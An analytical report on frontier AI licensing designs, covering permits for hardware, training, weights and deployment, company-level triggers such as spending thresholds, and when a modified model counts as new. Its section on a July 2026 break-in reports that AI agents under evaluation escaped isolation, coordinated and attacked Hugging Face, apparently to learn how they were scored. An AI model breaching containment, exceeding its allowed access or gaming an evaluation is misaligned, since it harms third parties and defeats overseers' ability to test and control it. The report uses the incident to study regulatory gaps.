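# Licensing the Developer, the Model or the Compute in Frontier AI Proposals

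## What a frontier AI license is and what it can be issued for

A frontier AI license is official permission that a company legally needs before it can take some step in building or offering the most capable general-purpose AI models. Licensing is long established in other industries. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses power reactors, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews a vaccine's trial data and draft labeling before a company can sell it. Frontier AI licensing exists mainly in papers, frameworks and bills. The closest American practice is informal. The Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models using criteria it has not specified, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

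The word "frontier" has no fixed legal meaning. It roughly covers general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, but lawmakers draw the line in different places. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the term "dual-use foundation models", while the EU's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that these terms are not synonyms, so the same model can be covered by one regime but not another.

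### License, registration, notification, liability

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) defines a licensing regime as one that authorizes someone to do something "otherwise legally prohibited". Most of what people like and dislike about licensing follows from that definition. Because the activity is prohibited by default, a company has to apply and wait while officials examine its application against some standard. Registration, on the same account, is closer to checking a box. The firm files its details so the state knows who is doing what, and then carries on.

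A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. Guha and colleagues mention American pesticide "registration", which is in effect a license because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before approving it.

A registry can also work much like a license. In July 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two co-authors proposed a national registry for the largest AI models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restates the plan. A developer would tell the government, in confidence, how much computation and data went into the model, what tests it had run and what it knew about the risks. It would not have to meet any standard or run any particular test. But commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new hire may legally work, so suspending a registration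 would shut the model out of the market. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Developers would only have to file information to register, but the government could later block the model, much as if it had suspended a license. The important feature of any scheme is whether an official can refuse permission, and at what point. Hadfield adds that the United States has no registration regime specific to AI, while China has them for algorithms and chatbots.

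Notification is lighter still. Under the Biden order, a developer training a model above a set size had to inform the government and share the results of red-teaming, but did not have to wait for an answer. In red-teaming, people try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025, which ended the requirement.

Under liability rules, a company pays after its model causes harm. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers without requiring a license to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the final text as requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. If a breach led to such harm, the attorney general could have sued.

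Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, class licensing as prevention, and liability as partly so, since the threat of damages changes what companies do beforehand. They see the case for prevention as strongest where harm is irreversible or arrives too fast for a court to matter. But legislators have to predict the harm and may well restrict a lot of harmless activity, which is a serious problem with a technology that people use for almost everything.

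*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, describes a middle course in which a supervisory authority sets binding safety standards and punishes breaches after they occur. If the agency is slow or short of staff, a developer can still release a model under this approach, whereas under licensing the developer must wait for approval. That difference probably explains much of the support for licensing and much of the opposition to it.

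In the United States, a licensing law would also have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines model licensing and concludes that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection without ruling out regulation.

### One model, from chips to release

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier system into three stages: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. A legislature could require a license for any of them. Following one model through these stages, with a couple of finer steps added, makes it clearer who would have to apply.

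Developing a frontier model starts in a data center, where thousands of specialized AI chips are wired into a cluster. Some developers own their hardware, but many rent it from a cloud company such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Engineers measure a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) it performs each second. Whoever runs the data center could need a license at this stage, though they may have no part in designing the model.

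Next the developer starts a training run. The model's weights are random numbers at first, and the run adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of data. The total number of operations this takes is the training compute, counted in FLOP. People often confuse this total with operations per second, which is a rate. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, describe SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 FLOP as operations "per second", although the figure is a total.

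Total training compute is a cluster's speed multiplied by the time it runs. A cluster that sustains 10^19 FLOP/s needs 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. In the same time, it could instead train ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, none of which would reach a 10^26 FLOP threshold. A rule based on a facility's speed can therefore cover quite different things from a rule based on a model's total training compute.

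The developer would need to seek permission for a training run before it starts, or the requirement would do little good. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development license could depend on security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run.

The developer then refines the model in post-training, using fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Ball and Ramakrishnan report that the first large run once took roughly 99 percent of training compute; by mid-2025 industry observers put the share of post-training at 10 to 20 percent, and many expected it to grow. Anyone drafting a license for "the training run" has to decide whether that includes post-training. Developers also keep changing their models after release, and Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough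 that the developer should have to reapply.

Staff use a model and hired testers probe it before it is released to the public. Anderljung and colleagues note that this blurs the line between development and deployment. Some models may never be released to the public. A company might keep one in-house to produce intellectual property that it then sells or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, to make money on the financial markets.

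Inference compute is the computation used to run a finished model, as opposed to training it. Since OpenAI's o1 model of September 2024, it has mattered for capability as well as cost, because models of that kind do better on many tasks when the operator gives them more of it, even though their weights stay the same. If the law required a license only for public release, a company would not need one to run an unreleased model with more inference compute.

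Release is the last step. The developer usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers use the model through a website or a programming interface, so it can withdraw the model later. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, which creates an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Revoking the license would then not retrieve copies already downloaded.

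Smith illustrates the scheme with Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft, which supplied the hardware for training ChatGPT, would need a license approving its high-performance data centers as sites for training such models. OpenAI would need a development license to train a frontier model in one of those centers, and then another license to offer the finished model to customers. Regulators could set different terms for each license, for instance on site security, evaluations during training and safeguards on the released product. Guha and colleagues note that Microsoft's own blueprint calls for licensing both large models and the data centers that host them.

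Smith does not insist on three licenses. A legislature could require one at the outset and make the developer keep to its conditions through deployment. Or it could license only deployment and refuse the license if the developer had trained the model carelessly. This last option looks the simplest to run, but it follows from Smith's own argument that refusal would come too late if a rival state stole the model from a badly secured cluster halfway through training. Refusing the deployment license months later would do nothing about the stolen copy.

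### Target and trigger

The drafter of a licensing law has to choose a regulatory target, which is what the regulator licenses and what the duties apply to. The target can be a firm, a model or training run, or a computing facility. The drafter also has to choose a trigger, the condition that brings someone under the rules. The target and trigger need not match, so a law with a compute threshold can license firms rather than models.

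A law can use the training compute of a single model to decide which developers it covers, then regulate each developer's conduct as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a statute that could apply to any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company has five models and only one is over that threshold. The statute would cover the company, and its duties could include how the company screens staff for sabotage risk, guards its algorithmic secrets and handles the four smaller models.

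It is useful to distinguish the trigger from the target because they fail in different ways. A trigger can exclude important models. OpenAI's o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A target can be too narrow even when the trigger covers the right models, since rules about how a developer treats those models do not cover the theft of an algorithm or a board's decision to quietly abolish a safety committee.

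Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to set both the trigger and the target at the level of the firm, though they accept the mixed design as a sensible intermediate step. Their sample text covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They leave open whether a covered firm should need a license. The possible duties they list range from disclosure to the kind of oversight applied to nuclear plants, which includes operating licenses.

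### From a Senate hearing to the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Licensing became a prominent proposal in Washington on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted him as suggesting a "combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of sophistication. This leaves much undecided, because licensing and registration impose very different burdens. Altman also proposed a new federal agency to license and audit models. By May 2025 the emphasis had shifted, and Fortune (2025) reported Altman telling lawmakers that the country needed "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

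In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published their fuller argument, which proposed a license to deploy a frontier model widely, modeled on drug approval, and possibly a second license to develop one. Requiring permission to develop a product is rarer, but they found precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before they test, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register, pass security checks and accept inspections.

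The paper considers licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, and warns that requiring it for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. It addresses the choice of what to license in a footnote, which notes that "one could license either the activity or the entity".

Others doubted that the government was ready. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier regulation that summer with technical help from Microsoft and OpenAI staff, listed licenses to train among the ideas that would be hard to put into practice. They argued that risk-management practices were immature, that agencies lacked expertise, and that a heavy regulatory burden might push developers to build systems that fell outside the legal definitions. They thought a registry was a feasible place to start.

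In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework for AI legislation, in the form of a short list of principles. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office calls for a "licensing regime" under an independent oversight body. Companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with that body. Licensing requirements would include registering information about the models and maintaining programs for risk management, data governance, testing before deployment and incident reporting. The body could audit "companies seeking licenses". The framework also provides for liability, with a right for injured people to sue.

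Under the senators' framework, companies register and seek licenses, and information about models goes on file, but the senators never specified what a license would be for. Readers have interpreted this differently. Smith describes the framework as a licensing regime for advanced AI models, while Guha and colleagues read it as granting licenses to companies that want to deploy such models and also requiring registration. The difference matters when a company that already holds a license trains a successor to its model. If the license belongs to the company, it can release the successor as long as its compliance programs are in order, but if the license belongs to the model, the company has to apply again and wait for the oversight body's decision before releasing it.

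## Permits for individual training runs and models

The most detailed plan for licensing models one at a time came from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group in Washington. In *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), CAIP announced the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, a model bill it wrote for members of Congress to borrow from. The bill would create a federal agency for frontier AI, and a developer would need that agency's permission at four points.

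The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the draft section by section in *RTFB*. He agrees with most of the draft's core ideas but dislikes many of its details, so his review is a useful guide to the problems it would cause.

Developers would need permits only for "high-concern" systems, which the draft defines by dangerous or near-frontier capability. For systems one tier down, a developer would register its plan before training and test the model every month. If the model scored too high on certain benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report it, because the system would now count as high-concern.

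### The four permits

| Permit | What it covers | What officials score | What requires a new permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One specific collection of hardware | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft | A substantial change or addition to the hardware |
| Training | One particular AI system | Intended capabilities and why they are safe, predictions, compute budget and schedule, protection against the model escaping | Features missing from the original application |
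| Weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' identities, protection against theft, limits on access, how dangerous the weights are | A different set of weights |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, monitoring and shutdown plans, catastrophic risks | A substantial change to the model or its users |

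The training application would probably be the hardest to write, because much of it is a forecast. Before the run begins, the developer has to state the highest capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why those are safe, and give a theory of how capabilities will develop during training. It also has to plan for the forecast being wrong, which could mean halting the run completely and telling the government. The application also covers who will receive which information during training and how the company would detect attempts at unauthorized access.

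To deploy a model, the developer would need evidence that it is "robustly aligned", which roughly means that it will act as its developer intends under any plausible conditions. Officials would also consider whether the model could copy itself and survive without human help, speed up AI research, or assist with biological weapons or hacking. The developer would have to explain how it would keep later fine-tuning and plug-ins from making the model more dangerous, which a company that publishes the model's weights could hardly do.

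Some factors apply to every permit, including the applicant's insurance, its plan for detecting incidents, its record of forecasting capabilities and its reputation. CAIP left the agency to write the scoring rules and set the standard for passing. The agency could also attach conditions, such as outside audits, break-in attempts by hired hackers, or limits on compute use.

Mowshowitz likes the headings but distrusts the scoring. Under it, a company would assemble very expensive resources, collect as many points as it could, and hope for approval without knowing what would be enough. He would turn many of the headings into fixed requirements, which would make the outcome easier to predict. But he also thinks companies can easily game technical rules, and it is doubtful that anyone could have written a good fixed rule for "robustly aligned" in 2024.

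Three human officials, chosen at random from a pool of "AI Judges", would decide each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, refuse it, impose conditions or request revisions. A company that lost could go to a standing appeals board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thinks this is backwards. Criminal courts give defendants several chances because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake, but the agency's worst mistake would be to approve a dangerous model, and three attempts make that more likely. His point holds if the danger is as large as CAIP believes, though appeals also protect developers from an unlucky choice of panel.

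### Coming back for another permit

A company with all four permits would have to return to the agency fairly often. It would need a new hardware permit to expand its cluster substantially and a new deployment permit to serve a substantially different group of users. The rule on training permits is harder to apply because the draft leaves "features" vague. Mowshowitz asked Google's Gemini model to interpret the clause. Under Gemini's interpretation, a custom chatbot built entirely from software around the model would count as a new feature, and even a button for clearing the chat history might. Making the model faster or more efficient would not count, although Mowshowitz considers such changes more relevant to safety. Gemini's interpretation has no legal force, but a company's lawyers would have to interpret the same clause.

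A training run changes the weights continually, and developers save many intermediate copies. If a weights permit covers only one set of weights, and officials have to judge how dangerous that set is, a developer will possess the weights before anyone can assess them. The agency could let the training permit cover everything the run produces until it ends, but then the weights permit would matter only for the finished model and for anyone who receives a copy.

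A fast track, with a form of less than two pages, would spare some developers most of these requirements. The draft's examples of eligible systems include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, weather forecasting, recommendation engines, search engines and image generators. Mowshowitz objects that the list classifies systems by purpose, even though the danger depends on their capabilities. A company could fine-tune a very capable general model into a recommendation engine, and the model might keep all its other abilities. He would let developers use the short form if they could show that their work creates no new danger. Fast-track applicants, research projects and open-source projects would pay no fee. The draft specifies no fees for other applicants.

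The fast track came up in a public argument about the draft. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, attacked the draft in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the draft "explicitly exempts" harmless systems such as weather models. Going by Mowshowitz's account, this is a little generous, because a developer still has to file a form and wait for an answer, though two pages is a light burden.

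The penalties are also peculiar. As Mowshowitz points out, they give a developer who expects a refusal a reason not to apply. Training a model after the agency refused a permit would be a felony, with 10 to 25 years in prison, while using or improving a frontier model without ever applying would be a misdemeanor, with six months to a year.

### The 2025 version

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP, 2025) rewrote the draft as the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which is also a proposal. The new version would exempt developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who build narrow systems. An independent auditor would have to certify that a model has adequate safeguards against catastrophe before the developer could receive a deployment permit. A new federal office would review the audit and could require further safeguards before issuing the permit. CAIP's announcement describes permits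 only for deployment, and lists minimum standards for security and customer checks at data centers.

This answers some objections to the first version. Far fewer companies would have to apply, and the office would start from an auditor's findings instead of scoring every plan itself. But if auditors depend on a handful of rich developers for their income, some will be tempted to go easy on them, so the office needs enough expertise to recognize a poor audit. In *Model Legislation* (2025), CAIP calls the new draft ambitious by the standards of Congress, but close to the minimum that would protect humanity.

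A draft House bill from 2026 also relies on auditors. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, developers would publish their safety frameworks and licensed auditors would check whether the developers follow them, but models would not need government approval before deployment.

### A veto after notice

In December 2024 senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which lapsed when that Congress ended a couple of weeks later. It would have covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models of that size built for fields such as biology or hacking.

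Before deploying such a model, a developer would have had to run an evaluation designed by a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, then send the Office the results and a written notice. The evaluation could cover only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and would have measured them against what a person could do without the model.

The Office could choose whether to review the model. If it did, it had to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice and report the result within five more. It could prohibit deployment if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce those risks, but it had to explain why. The developer could then request a second review, which the Office had to prioritize, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each had a 90-day limit, so the whole process could take about nine months if the developer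 lost at every stage. Knowingly deploying a prohibited model was punishable by up to ten years in prison.

No provision required the developer to wait during the review, though the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without them, a developer could apparently have released its model the day after sending its notice, since the offense was to deploy a model that the Office had already prohibited.

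Officials can keep a model off the market under either scheme, but the schemes differ when officials are slow or unsure. If ten developers file in the same quarter and the staff can examine only six models, CAIP's 2024 draft makes the other four developers wait, and their competitors may get ahead of them. The Senate bill lets the other four models go on sale without a review, which exposes the public to any risks a review would have caught. Understaffing is a realistic worry, because CAIP's draft allows for the possibility that the agency will miss its 60-day deadline, and the Senate bill authorized only $50 million for its Office.

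Suppose officials examine a model and cannot tell whether it would help someone make a weapon. An applicant for a permit has to persuade them, so they can refuse if they remain unsure. To use the veto, however, the Office first has to determine that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks. An official with only a suspicion would find that determination hard to defend on appeal, and would probably let the model through.

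If the government licenses training and deployment separately, a company might get permission to train, spend an enormous sum on the run, and then fail to get permission to deploy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, advise regulators to state clearly what entitlement a developer has and when it begins. Otherwise the company is likely to argue in court that its training permit gave it some right to deploy.

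OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions in 2026 on a veto over model deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block deployment, and that a developer could release its model if the evaluator missed the deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed aviation-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

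### Drugs, aircraft and software that changes weekly

People who favor permits for models often point to medicines and aircraft, whose approval systems Mark and Scher describe. The Federal Aviation Administration issues a type certificate for an aircraft's design, then a production certificate that lets the manufacturer build copies. A drug company conducts laboratory research and human trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results, and monitoring continues after the drug goes on sale. Nuclear plants need a permit for construction and a license to operate, and this two-step process is probably the closest match for CAIP's 2024 draft.

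In all of these industries, the product the regulator examines is nearly identical to the one people later use. A pill from next year's batch has the same active ingredient as the pill in the trial. In one respect AI suits this approach even better than aircraft do, because copies of a model's weights are exact and no one has to inspect a factory. But developers keep changing their models. If a company updates its model every week and a review takes 60 days, it will have eight newer versions by the time the first one gets its permit. The company can freeze the model while it waits, which also delays safety fixes, or it can ask the agency to approve changes in advance.

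The FDA has already faced this problem with medical software that uses machine learning. It had typically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after they go on sale, and a change beyond the original approval would probably need another review. In a discussion paper, the FDA considered how to let software keep learning while still reviewing its changes. Later draft guidance set out a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. The FDA reviews this plan with the product, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

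The EU's AI Act, which is in force, takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. Under *Recital 128*, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment if its intended purpose changes or if it is changed in a way that may affect its compliance. Changes that result from the system's continued learning do not count if the provider planned for them and the original assessment covered them.

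Such plans work best for a product with a narrow job. The maker of a program that finds tumors on scans can say that it will retrain it on images from new scanners, and can set the accuracy each new version must reach. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything customers will do with it, and may not know what the next round of training will add. CAIP's training permit suggests a way around this, because the applicant states the highest capabilities it intends and what it will do if the model exceeds them. An agency could approve every update below that ceiling in one decision. It would need tests that can show when a model exceeds the ceiling, and someone would have to run them on each version.

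Even with pre-approved changes, the agency has to move quickly. Mark and Scher consider approval a sound policy, but they warn that the procedures American agencies must follow may be too slow to keep up with the technology.

### What counts as a new model

If a permit covers one model, the law has to define where that model ends and the next one begins. Developers will want a generous definition of the old model, since it saves them an application. The boundary is unclear for at least four common practices:

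- **Fine-tuning** can give a model a new skill or remove its safeguards, often with very little computation.
- **Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. It needs hardly any computation, so there may be no training run to license.
- **Scaffolding** is software around a model that gives it tools, memory or a way to work with other models. The weights stay the same, but the system can do more.
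- **Continual updating** replaces a model in small steps. No single step seems important, though after a year the product may be quite different.

Scaffolding complicates any law that licenses models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, so they consider the single model a poor regulatory target. A permit for each component would leave the complete system unexamined.

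CERRE, a European research center on regulation, describes in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) how a company that modifies another company's high-risk system can become its legal provider in the EU. The company that made the change takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider may end up having to help with compliance. CERRE thinks general-purpose models and agents make this harder because their intended purpose is less obvious.

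Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third figure indicates how the Commission will apply the AI Act. Providers have duties such as documentation, with further safety duties for the most capable models, but they do not need a license.

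Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A bank that fine-tunes the model would become a provider if it used one third of that amount, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the bank uses 10^22 FLOP, it has used one two-thousandth of what would make it a provider. If it does not know the original training compute and cannot estimate it, the guidelines use one third of a legal threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, that threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so the bank would become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still far more than it used.

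A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature uses fixed thresholds instead. Fine-tuning would create a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The EU's threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. For an original model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, it would be 10^26, more than three times the Massachusetts figure.

Both tests are easy to apply, and they exempt the thousands of small companies that fine-tune models for ordinary purposes. But compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Merging models would almost never reach either threshold. Three companies could modify a model in turn, each using 30 percent of the original compute, and on a plain reading none would become a provider. Post-training on the scale that leading developers used in mid-2025 would also have stayed under one third of the original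 compute, though it produced models with much better reasoning.

The one-third test also applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies a model. If the provider itself keeps training the model, the Commission treats the result as the same model. This works tolerably in the EU, where the provider's duties continue throughout the model's life. Under a permit system it would be a large loophole, because a company could get one model approved and keep improving it indefinitely.

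Another option is to judge a changed model by its capabilities. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed a UK licensing system that would automatically approve applications with no significant capability upgrade. This fits the purpose of a license better than a compute test, which is simpler but misses important changes. However, someone would have to test nearly every new version to find out whether it qualifies for automatic approval.

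### The break-in of July 2026

Many licensing proposals apply only when a company releases a model, so they don't cover harm the model causes during testing before then. In July 2026, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had found a way to communicate, and that hundreds of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored.

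A license to release a model would not have applied, because the agents were being tested rather than serving customers. The Senate bill of 2024 defined deployment as giving someone access to a model outside the developer's custody, so OpenAI would not have had to send a notice. The bill included cybersecurity and red-teaming standards for developers, which might have helped. It would also have required developers to test their models for cyber risks before deployment. The break-in happened during such a test, so a law that requires dangerous-capability testing also needs rules for containing the tests.

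CAIP's 2024 draft comes closer, though none of its four permits fits exactly. The hardware permit covers the security of the computers, and the weights permit covers theft and access. The deployment permit covers a specific set of users. An agency could count researchers running an evaluation as users, but then a developer would need the permit before it could collect the evidence to apply for it. To get the training permit, a developer has to explain how it will keep the model from escaping during training. This requirement would have applied if the evaluation was part of training, but if training had finished, it would have applied only if the agency had extended the permit's conditions to cover testing.

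It is unclear whether a training permit would have prevented the attack. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated and would presumably have said so in its application. Officials who read the plan might well have approved it. Inspectors who tried to break out of the test environment themselves would have had a better chance of finding the gap, and CAIP's draft lets the agency require such penetration testing as a condition. But the group's 2025 version, as announced, ties the audit to deployment, so the audit could have come after the break-in.

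ARI's 2026 blueprint would instead let the government ask a court to halt a model's development, internal use or release if the blueprint's other safeguards fail. No one would need permission before running an evaluation. Officials could act only after learning of the danger, and in this case they would probably have learned of it after the agents had broken in.

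## Licensing the company that develops the models

A license held by the company could have applied to the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because the license's conditions can cover everything the company does with its models, released or not.

In July 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan made a detailed case for regulating AI at the level of the company, which they call entity-based regulation. They propose a structure for regulation but do not endorse licensing, and they say they may disagree with each other about what duties it should impose. Ball now has a stake in how AI companies are regulated, since by July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI, according to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026).

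### Why regulate the firm

Some of the risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, such as the theft of an algorithm or sabotage by an employee, do not come from any one model. Models can also be more dangerous together. Suppose a company's best model is a skilled autonomous agent that has no secret knowledge about biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company does. Each might pass an evaluation alone, but the agent could query the weaker model. Hundreds of small models can also work in parallel on one task, and an official who examined them one at a time would probably find nothing alarming.

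Model permits can deal with part of this. For example, the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft attached security conditions to its hardware and weights permits. But algorithms are neither hardware nor weights, and none of the draft's four permits covers how a company screens its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that firms change more slowly than models. They put the number of American firms at the frontier in 2025 at five to ten, few enough for a legislator without technical training to follow. By contrast, an article on the legal site JD Supra cites a projection of around 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. These counts slightly overstate how much harder models are to track than firms, because a handful of companies could train most of those 200.

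Finally, they argue that placing duties on a firm avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A company would report regularly on whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and how it had looked for them. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to increase capability greatly or add serious risk. This duty would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a change to the surrounding software.

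This helps less than it first appears to, because someone still has to decide what counts as a large gain in capability, and a company that wants to avoid disclosure will argue about that instead. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, shows how hard this problem is to avoid. It sorts developers into tiers partly by their spending. But according to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would also have to publish a report on each new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for what counts as a substantial modification.

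The FRONTIER Act is not law and may change. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models.

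Most of Ball and Ramakrishnan's case supports regulating firms, but much less of it supports a firm-based trigger. The risk of stolen algorithms is a good reason to impose duties on companies, but it doesn't help a legislature decide which companies to cover. They defend a firm-based trigger by pointing to the slower pace of change among firms and the difficulty of counting training compute.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

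The sample text covers any person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work to train models on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim that they will perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration.

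Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require safety frameworks from developers that spent at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months. For a company with steady spending, that threshold is about $333 million a year, a third of the earlier figure.

Three invented firms show the difference:

| Firm | Research spending over three years | More than $1 billion in one year | At least $1 billion in 36 months |
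|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory | $4 billion, $6 billion, $9 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | $150 million, $350 million, $600 million | Not covered | Covered in the third year |
| Conglomerate with three AI subsidiaries | $400 million a year in each subsidiary | Covered only if the law adds the subsidiaries together | Covered even if the law counts each one separately |

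The law would clearly cover the laboratory, including its small models as well as its large ones. The start-up is a harder case. If it plans to spend $1.2 billion in its fourth year, the sample text covers it from the start of that year. A licensing law needs a rule like this, based on planned spending, because permission has to come before the activity. However, officials would have to learn about the plan, and a start-up could budget $950 million in January and raise the figure in November.

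Ball chose research spending because companies already track it. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a September 2025 interview, Ball argued that research costs are tax-deductible, so companies record them accurately and tend to overstate them. This argument may not be very strong, because the ordinary costs of running a business are generally deductible too. A company could therefore relabel some research as customer service and lose little.

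The definition of research spending also creates counting problems. Ball's draft includes expenditures "predominantly attributable" to frontier research, as recognized under standard American accounting rules. Suppose a company spends $2 billion a year on a cluster that trains models 45 percent of the time and serves customers the rest. On a literal reading, none of that money counts, although $900 million of it paid for research. Under the accounting rules, a company that rents chips also records the whole cost as it goes, while one that buys them spreads the cost over several years.

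The House bill deals with the second problem by counting AI development spending whether the company expenses it immediately or spreads it over time. It also counts all AI development, including security and evaluation. This makes the total harder to manipulate, but a company that hires more safety testers moves closer to the threshold.

### Subsidiaries and part-owners

The conglomerate in the table could escape the sample text, which covers "an individual or entity" and does not mention corporate groups. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this and reply that American law already has ways to handle such maneuvers. In corporate law, a court can "pierce the veil", treating a company and its owner as one when the owner has abused the separation between them. Labor law has a test for whether nominally separate businesses are a single enterprise, and banking law has tests for common control. Ball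 and Ramakrishnan add that so few firms are at the frontier that an attempt at evasion would be obvious.

Officials would probably notice a company restructuring. But courts usually pierce the corporate veil after the harm, and a licensing agency needs to know in advance who must apply. Tests of common control suit the agency better because the law defines control before anyone restructures.

Ball's draft statute includes such a test. It adds together the spending of affiliates, and one company controls another if it owns at least 25 percent of the voting interests, can appoint most of the board or otherwise has a controlling influence. This definition of control closely follows the American law on bank holding companies. Under Ball's test, the conglomerate's spending is $3.6 billion over 36 months however many subsidiaries it creates.

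The 25 percent rule could also cover companies that no one is worried about. If the large laboratory bought 30 percent of a 20-person start-up that fine-tunes small models for dentists, the start-up would apparently have to publish a framework for catastrophic risk, because it is a developer under Ball's draft and its affiliates' spending counts as its own. Under a licensing law, it might need a license. The draft lets a developer explain which models its framework excludes, which would reduce the paperwork but not remove the duty to publish.

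The House bill defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or that another entity controls in that way. Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably reject that reading, but the definition in California's SB 53, a transparency law in force, avoids the problem. As published by Counsel Stack, it covers control exercised "directly or indirectly".

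Ownership tests do not cover independent companies that cooperate. Four firms could each spend $900 million a year and agree by contract to share what they learn, and none would cross an annual threshold of $1 billion. A licensing law that relied on common control would not stop such arrangements, though antitrust law might stop some of them.

### Banks and medicines

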